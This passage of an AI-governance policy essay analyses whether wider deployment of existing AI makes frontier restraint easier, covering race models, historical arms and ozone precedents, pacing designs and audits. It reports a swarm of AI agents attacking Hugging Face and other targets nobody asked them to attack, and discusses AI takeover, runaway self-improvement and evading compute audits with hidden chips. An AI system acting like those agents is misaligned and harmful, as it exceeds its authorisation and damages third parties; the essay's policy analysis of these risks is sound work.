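| Both get them only if both wait, but each government counts only its gain over the other | 84% |
| The same, but the rival gets 15 | No confidence is enough |

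As with the cost of restraint, fuller use helps only if a country must hold back to get the full benefit. If it can race and improve its hospitals at the same time, waiting and rushing become more attractive by the same amount. In the last row, mutual waiting is worth 54 + 10 − 15 = 49 to the home government, less than the 50 it expects from rushing alone. Restraint then fails even though it would make people in both countries better off.

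The 10 points can also change the kind of game. If the home government considers a rival-led order as bad as extinction, the halfway compromise is worth 50 and mutual waiting is worth 45. Rushing is then better whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries get the 10 points only by waiting together, mutual waiting is worth 55 and the race becomes a stag hunt again. The home government would still need to be 83% sure that its rival will wait.

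Absolute benefits are much less likely to move a government that doesn't believe in the danger, a possibility Carlsmith also raises. If the government puts the risk from rushing at 1%, rushing alone is worth 99 and waiting at most 60, so fuller use would have to add at least 39 points to the value of waiting. Convincing evidence of the risk would probably do more to change such a government's mind than benefits such as better hospitals.

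### Does national strength come from inventing AI or from spreading it?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through many industries rather than, as people tend to assume, by dominating a few leading ones. Wellisz's (2024) review, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, describes this as the book's central claim. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology because almost every part of an economy can use it.

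Ding draws his cases from the industrial revolutions. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools through American factories and to schools that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the 1980s, Japan was ahead in parts of electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but computers spread more widely through the American economy. Ding told The Wire China that political leaders are fixating on the wrong things in the AI race, and that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also treats adoption across industries as the right measure, since the lead on benchmarks changes hands every month.

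If Ding is right, the ten hospitals and the software firm contribute to their country's relative strength as well as its welfare. In the simple model where value is capability times use, a country that uses 40% of a model with capability 100 gets 40 units, while a rival that uses 20% of a model with capability 150 gets 30. A government that believed this could limit its frontier developers without fearing decline, as long as its firms and public services used existing models well.

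States would still compete, but some of the competition would shift from building models to using them. OpenAI already appeals to this rivalry when it promotes adoption to governments. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) warns that a few countries will "pull further ahead" while others fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. Among more than 70 countries where people use ChatGPT heavily, some use three times as much of its reasoning per person as others. Wealth doesn't fully explain the gap, since Vietnam and Pakistan are among the leading users of agentic tools. The first partners in OpenAI's program for schools include Estonia, Jordan and Kazakhstan.

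Reasoning per person is a poor measure of national power, but competing to make the best use of AI in schools is much safer than competing to build superintelligence first. However, a country anxious about falling behind in adoption may also want the best model available. Warning countries that they are falling behind could therefore strengthen the fear that makes restraint difficult.

Recursive self-improvement could break Ding's pattern, because capability can keep growing after use has reached its limit. If the rival's capability rose from 150 to 1,000 while it still used only 20%, it would get 200 units, twice what the other country could get from full use of its older model. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning about the difficulty of a joint pause: "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

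It is uncertain how long such a lead would last. Whitfill imagines that OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without paying for the earlier steps. The competitor could do this only if OpenAI sold GPT-8 or failed to protect it. Whitfill thinks developers are more likely to use their best models internally and release much weaker ones, which would slow competitors.

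Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, accept that a small lead might compound into a large one, but doubt that it would allow a country to dominate the others indefinitely. The leader would have to reduce the harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a tolerable level, which would require many difficult technical conditions to hold. However, fear of such dominance could itself cause a war, because a country that expected it might attack before the leader was ready. Higher incomes from existing AI would do little to calm this fear, and might even pay for the attack.

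Both sides would also need to expect recursive self-improvement for it to dominate their plans. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes it as the dominant working theory in American frontier labs, while Beijing's idea of advanced AI is shaped more by China's shortage of computing power. If Chinese leaders don't expect a runaway lead, they may feel less pressure to race, but they would also have less reason to make concessions for an agreement that prevents one.

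Ding's argument is strongest for economic power over decades, although the industrial revolutions supply only a few cases. It is a weaker guide to specific military and intelligence advantages. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Ding and Allan Dafoe use the example of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies change warfare broadly but slowly, and favor armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Codebreaking can bring an advantage much faster, because hospitals, factories and even most of the army don't need to adopt anything, and one agency with one sufficiently capable model might be enough.

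### Offering AI to countries that accept limits

A leading country could try to make restraint more attractive by sharing the benefits of its AI with others. Carlsmith mentions a 2024 proposal by Amodei in which a coalition of democracies uses "carrots and sticks" to bring other countries into a global system for governing AI. The carrot is a share of the benefits, and the stick is the coalition's military superiority. Countries that joined would gain in absolute terms but have to accept a relative disadvantage.

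Getting more from existing models may appeal to countries that don't expect to build a frontier model anyway. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) proposes first deciding what a job requires, asking whether it needs AI at all, and then choosing the smallest model that is good enough. It also proposes a cap on total resource use, so that growing use doesn't cancel the gains in efficiency. The paper recommends this approach over copying the huge American and Chinese programs or simply putting a local interface on foreign AI. A country that followed this plan would lose little from a limit on frontier training. But the paper also calls for India to be able to run, inspect and adapt its own systems, so access to an American company's model would meet only some of the framework's aims.

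Countries also have reason to doubt that access would last. In June 2026, according to Goldstein, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, citing unspecified national security concerns. A government that had given up its own AI program in return for access to those models would have lost them and had no program of its own to replace them.

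Patell and Guest explain why promises of this kind are hard to believe. They study a promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but the problems also apply to a promise to share. A country may have good reasons to keep its word today and far fewer once AI has made it much stronger. Losing a sum of money that would deter it now could seem trivial after years of very fast growth. Its leaders may change, or may want different things once they have more power. The promise becomes more credible if the leading country hands over something it can't take back, such as chips on the other country's soil or a copy of the model, but these would also most help the other country build a stronger model.

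China is a harder case than India because it already has good models of its own and needs American ones less. Goldstein thinks China is unlikely to join a pause and describes it as determined to erase the American lead in computing power. Offering China medical AI would not address its fear of being permanently behind. An agreement would probably have to address the two countries' relative position directly, for example by limiting the largest training runs in both and giving each a way to check on the other.

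### Three earlier attempts to replace what a limit takes away

States have restricted technologies before and provided substitutes for some of what they gave up. The three cases below differ in whether the substitute came before the restraint and whether it spread the capability the restraint was meant to contain.

| Restraint | Substitute | Came before the restraint? | What it replaced | Spread the restricted capability? |
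|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Other coolants, sprays and foams | Only for the easy uses | Nearly all civilian uses | No, but some substitutes did other damage |
| American halt to nuclear tests, 1992 | Simulation and laboratory experiments | Only in part | Checks on existing weapons | Hardly, but it preserved the capability where it existed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Help with civilian nuclear technology | Yes | Power and research, but not the security of having a bomb | Yes, in some cases |

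Research on substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, grew after countries agreed to limit CFCs in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) counted the patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 promising substitutes and found few before 1987. Patents then rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%, relative to those on similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. A more cautious method gave increases of 135% and 180%. These results are evidence against the common belief that countries agreed because industry already had replacements. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents should have jumped as soon as countries signed, but they rose gradually over several years.

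Some reductions in CFC use were easy even before the treaty, because manufacturers could replace aerosol cans with pump sprays and factories could recycle CFCs. Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder because they needed new chemicals, and companies had to learn how toxic these were and how to use them in their equipment. Countries at first agreed only to halve CFC use by 1998. They negotiated a complete ban in the early 1990s, when alternatives looked more achievable. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, which gave them a reason to do so.

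In the deployment argument, people first get more value from existing AI and then find restraint easier. The Montreal case suggests that the order could be reversed, with a modest but binding limit pushing companies to develop substitutes. A limit on frontier training might similarly give developers a reason to move their engineers to hospital software. However, frontier AI is harder to replace than CFCs, which gave no country a military advantage and could be swapped for other coolants that still kept food cold.

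The substitutes also caused a new problem. Industry moved from CFCs to hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which do less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), many of which are powerful greenhouse gases. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Annexes* (2019) now list HFC-134a, a common coolant, as a controlled substance with a warming potential of 1,430, meaning that a kilogram warms the climate as much over a century as 1,430 kilograms of carbon dioxide. According to EPA (2016), the American environmental regulator, it took until November 2015 for all 197 parties to agree to work on limits for HFCs. Governments that promote sub-frontier AI as a safe substitute should probably expect to revise their list too, for instance if better scaffolding makes an allowed model good at hacking.

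The ozone agreement also included sharing. Richer countries paid into a Multilateral Fund that helped poorer ones switch to substitutes. But C2ES (2015), a climate think tank, reports that countries at a 2015 workshop were still asking whether a few companies' patents would keep them from getting the newest substitutes. States that promise to share AI would need to settle similar questions about licenses and prices.

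Nuclear testing is closer to the military side of AI. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests. Congress set up a program in 1993 to check the aging weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. Scientists already had simulation codes and decades of test data, but much of the program's equipment came later. In 1995 President Clinton made the program a condition of American support for a complete test ban. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, concluded in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* in 2012 that the country could keep its weapons safe and reliable without tests if it kept funding the work.

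Simulation gave the government what it most needed from testing, which was reassurance about the weapons it already had. It did not help newcomers much, because the simulations depend on data from past explosions. That made the ban easier for established nuclear powers to accept and more objectionable to India, which refused to sign in 1996. India complained, among other things, that the treaty let the nuclear powers keep refining their arsenals without explosions. It tested weapons in 1998. The American Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that simulation would be good enough. Countries that are behind in AI could make the same complaint as India about a freeze that let today's leading developers keep improving their existing models.

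The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for benefit sharing. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty recognized their right to peaceful nuclear technology and called for wide cooperation on it. The United States had begun offering such help through its Atoms for Peace program in 1953, 15 years before the 1968 treaty. Reactors could provide electricity and medical isotopes, but not the protection that some governments wanted from a bomb.

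Civilian nuclear assistance could, however, help a government build nuclear weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann analyzed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons program and to succeed at it, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the risk. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

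One objection to this evidence is that governments that secretly want a bomb may seek civilian help, in which case the help is partly a result of their plans. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with nuclear energy programs were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Such programs attract outside scrutiny, and a country that depends on foreign fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions. The two findings are partly compatible, because Fuhrmann studied assistance and Miller studied energy programs. Help can make a bomb easier to build even if dependence on suppliers makes the attempt riskier.

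For AI, this suggests sharing finished products before the means of making them. A country can use new drugs, weather forecasts and mammogram readings without learning how to train a frontier model, whereas chips, model weights and training for AI engineers would bring it closer to building one. But finished products are the easiest kind of help for a supplier to withdraw, so countries that accepted limits in return would want several suppliers or a large stock of the promised products.

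## What kind of restraint would keep the benefits, and who would do the work?

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that the signatories wanted the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development when necessary, but did not ask for a pause.

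Amodei's September essay went further, arguing that companies must slow down because AI was speeding up the research that produces better AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators and that democracies agree on limits, then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed him, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. A statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) urged the companies to negotiate a common pace that third parties could verify.

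Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means. As a result, opponents attack plans that supporters aren't proposing, and supporters promise benefits that may never appear. The ten hospitals would also lose much more under some designs for restraint than under others.

### What would each design leave in place?

The simplest design is to cap the computing power a developer may use to train one model. Millidge's selective pause would instead forbid training AI for AI research, hardware design, or the kind of long-term strategy that could help it seize power, and permit nearly everything else.

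Lifland and colleagues suggest fixing how companies divide their chips, for example with at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, whereas capability research alone gets 66% in Dean and Larsen's illustration of the present. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after a much stronger model is trained, nobody could use it to make future frontier models more capable.

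| Design | What the hospitals could use | What inspectors must check | How a company might get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Existing models and new ones below the cap | Data centers and the size of training runs | Better training methods, or more compute for running models |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Existing models with more chips behind them, and slowly improving new ones | What every chip is doing | Classifying capability research as something else |
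| Millidge's selective pause | Nearly everything, including large new models for biology | The data and practice tasks in every large training run | Presenting AI research tasks as general science |
| Wait of 60–90 days | Everything, including the newest model | Which model helps with AI research | Using the new model on hidden chips |

The hospitals would lose the least from the wait, but it would also gain much less time than the year or two Amodei had hoped for. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find a similar delay for superintelligence. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modeling, so they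 aren't independent.

Gould and Bostock explain that during the wait, research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. For a rough estimate of the delay, suppose each new model would double a developer's research labor. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress depends on labor to the power 0.55, so research with the old model would run at 68% of its speed with the new one. A 60-day wait would then lose 19 days of progress, and one such wait for each of six model generations would lose 114 days.

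Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) presents the gap between this and Amodei's recommendation as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer wholly inadequate and assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits would total just 84 days.

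Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to at least January. Lifland calculates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the actual delay is somewhat longer. Other research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's restraint is real but small, as one would expect from a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind.

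Reallocating chips would probably slow development more. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They consider this too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to negotiate something more durable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a cap on research compute as about as good as a wait, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait has more effect in the long term.

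Of these designs, minimum shares fit the deployment argument best. If the value of AI services grows with the square root of the compute behind them, as Gan assumes, raising the customers' share of compute from 20% to 70% would increase that value by almost 90%. The hospitals would gain something as soon as the restraint began, if they and other customers had enough useful work for the extra chips.

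Another approach is to regulate risk directly. In June, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers, and one of his November principles would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had kept up. Lifland and colleagues think the ideal rule would cap risk, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A harmless new model for hospitals could then go ahead without delay. But nobody can yet measure such risks well, and a 1% monthly cap would still allow a risk of about 11% a year.

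### Who would check?

Carlsmith considers computing power the most promising thing to regulate because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment for producing them. Large data centers are also hard to hide. An inspector could enforce a cap on training compute without reading the developer's code.

But a government would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability constant. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the cap would have to fall to about 35% of its previous level each year. After three years, it would be at 4% of its original level and might start to block specialized models that had been far below it. The cap's burden on the hospitals could therefore start small and become large.

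Millidge concedes that enforcement is the selective pause's weak point. Developers can change their training data and practice tasks at any time, so inspectors would have to watch continuously. They would also have to make difficult judgments. For example, a practice task in which a model repairs failing hospital software also teaches it to repair failing software at an AI company. A developer could also argue that AI research tasks make a model better at biology, and might be right. Under a selective pause, companies would have more business to lose by breaking the rules, but they would also have many more ways to break them unnoticed.

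Dean and Larsen's proposal has a milder version of the same problem. Before the auditors saw any figures, a company would log every job on its chips, and AI and human reviewers would decide which jobs improve capabilities. Dean and Larsen would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety, but they admit they can't define the boundary precisely. On their fuller website, they say that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic audit, and that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% limit could be using 21%, or 1.4 times its allowance.

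Even Amodei's simple wait would need such audits. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break nearly any rule about AI research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. The auditors should be independent of the companies. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, so it has a commercial interest in how the rules turn out.

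For safety research, Lifland and colleagues propose that auditors check whether a company has published its code and results, with few exceptions, rather than judge whether each project is really about safety. This avoids the problem of defining safety research. A company would gain little from disguising capability research as safety research if its competitors could soon read it, although a rival state could read it too.

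Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcement within one country, since governments already ban some kinds of research, such as work on chemical weapons. Enforcement between rival countries is much harder. If the United States wanted permission for a new model, it might have to show its methods to international inspectors, some of whom could pass them to China. Millidge's pause would make this problem worse because inspectors would need to see the training data and practice tasks, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Carlsmith also warns that the surveillance needed to make sure nobody was secretly improving AI methods would itself be frightening.

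### How soon could others catch up?

Suppose the leading developer stops and a project with less compute continues. If the compute needed for the leader's level of performance halves every $T$ months, a project with a share $s$ of the leader's compute reaches that level after

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{1}{s}$$

months. With Ho and colleagues' central estimate of eight months, a project with 10% of the compute catches up in just over two years. This table uses the central estimate and both ends of its 95% confidence interval.

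| Compute needed halves every | Catch-up time with 10% of the compute | Catch-up time with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |

More recently, Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold fall in training compute among major developers, which implies halving about every five months and suggests the faster end of the range. However, methods that reduce the compute needed for a weak ability may help less at the frontier. AI's help with research could shorten the halving time further, but Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would be working on them with less compute for experiments.

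The formula also holds the smaller project's compute constant. If the project tripled its chips every year while its methods improved at the central rate, it would catch up from 10% in about 13 months. A restraint agreement therefore needs to limit the growth of outsiders' compute as well as the leaders' training runs.

The 10% case is close to the actual balance of compute between the United States and China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If China began with American methods and combined all its chips, it would take about 25 months, according to the formula, to reach a frontier at which the United States had stopped. Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because, as AI takes over more of the research, adding chips increasingly amounts to adding researchers.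 This suggests that the United States could recover quickly from a modest slowdown, but its extra chips don't advance research while they are idle or restricted to other work.

Lifland and colleagues add that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Fuller use of existing models can make a slowdown easier to get through, but it can't extend the time available.

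### Is deployment a good use of AI labor meant for safety?

For a foundation or government that wants to reduce the danger from AI, the best use of its AI labor is the one that adds most to what others would do anyway. Companies already have good reason to connect hospital records, because hospitals pay them for it. Suppose connecting the ten hospitals is worth $50 million to patients, but there is a 90% chance that a company would do it without the foundation. The foundation's help is then worth $5 million on average. A search for a sleeping sickness drug might be worth only $20 million, but if there is just a 10% chance that anyone else would pay for it, the foundation's help is worth $18 million on average.

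The figures are invented, but they show why such money should go where customers can't or won't pay. Examples include public clinics with no budget for software, diseases that mainly affect poor people, and repairs to free software that millions of companies use but none maintains. This is a problem for the deployment argument, because people with neglected diseases have very little influence on AI companies or powerful governments. Helping them may do a lot of good without making restraint much more likely.

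Defensive security is a better candidate because it benefits both poor and powerful people and reduces the danger directly. Carlsmith doubts that safety efforts should focus on society's general capacity, but he includes stronger computer security among the uses of AI labor for safety. He also includes defenses against biological attack, such as rapid diagnostic tests, better disease surveillance and vaccines. These defenses would protect people whether or not restraint held. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) similarly asks for investment in making biological and cyber attacks harder.

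Anthropic has shown that AI can do some of this work. According to Parekh, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models did much of the searching. Anthropic had an obvious reason to protect itself. A small water company has the same need but no AI researchers, so public money could make a much bigger difference there.

The main competing use for this labor is research on making AI itself safe. Carlsmith considers automating that research the most important use of AI for safety. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can speed up safety work enormously but can't yet overpower humanity, and he would try to stay there as long as possible. Amodei also thinks timing matters. In 2023, he thought a pause would do little good because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior, whereas today's models can. If this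 period is short, using chips during it to write discharge letters instead of doing safety research means giving up a lot.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this competition with a setup similar to Gan's model of "learn then replay". A regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long the lab can delay new capabilities. In the model, taking compute from customers for safety research, with more taken early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also takes compute from capability research.

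This result is a problem for anyone who wants both more deployment and more safety, since it suggests that moving compute from deployment to safety greatly reduces the risk. However, Gan also finds that the best source of compute for safety depends on how much customers would gain from reaching the end of the frontier race. If they would gain a great deal, taking some of their present compute hurts them less than delay would, but if they would gain less, it is better to cut capability research as well. The deployment argument predicts smaller gains from stronger models, at least for a while. If it is right, more of the compute for safety should come from capability research, and customers can keep more of theirs.

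People are easier than chips to divide between deployment and safety work because their skills differ. A nurse who trains colleagues to check discharge summaries could not study deception in language models instead. Anthropic has taken its additional safety workers from capability research. Parekh reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following. Moving staff this way seems right. Commercial deployment can mostly pay for itself, so AI labor meant for safety should go first to alignment research and to defenses that no customer will buy.

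### Would people reward the benefits or react to the harm?

Deploying existing AI more widely could also affect political support for restraint. If people see AI helping them, they may become more patient about the next model. But they may also credit AI companies and trust them with something stronger. Amodei's essays show how the second reaction can happen. He begins with the diseases that AI might cure, and he gives AI's "great benefits" as one of his reasons for opposing a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds these openings frustrating because Amodei asserts that AI can turn out well without arguing for it, but voters who have seen AI help a relative may believe this without much argument.

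In 2026, an accident did more than any benefit to create support for restraint, at least among AI companies' leaders. Amodei gave OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face as one of his two main reasons for slowing down, although nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Leicht expects governments to try to slow AI eventually, either because its speed frightens policymakers or because harmful incidents keep happening, and neither reason has much to do with how well hospitals use existing models.

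Wide deployment will cause accidents of its own. Suppose a model leaves a drug allergy out of one discharge summary in 100,000. If the ten hospitals write a million summaries a year, that is about ten dangerous errors. Doctors may have made more errors than this before, but newspapers will report the model's. Layoffs could also be more noticeable than AI's benefits, since a clerk who loses a job to AI knows why, while a patient whose tumor AI found early may never hear that it was involved.

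Anger about such harms could help pass a limit on frontier models, but people may not distinguish between a mammography program and a system that does AI research. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its nuclear power plants, including those that had run safely for decades. A similar reaction against AI would take away the tools that are supposed to make restraint bearable.

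Carlsmith worries about the opposite reaction, in which a badly designed restraint causes a backlash without making anyone safer. A rule that made hospitals disconnect their model would invite such a backlash. A wait before new models can do AI research probably would not, because most people would never notice it. But voters who don't notice a rule won't defend it when developers ask the government to relax it.

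The law can encourage careful deployment, which reduces the danger of a public reaction against all AI. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with new safety rules. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that liability is enough without regulation. In the hospitals, liability gives the developer and the managers a financial reason to test the summaries before using them on every ward. Testing slows adoption and so reduces the early gains that the deployment argument relies on, but a few months' delay would harm the case for restraint less than a scandal over avoidable deaths.
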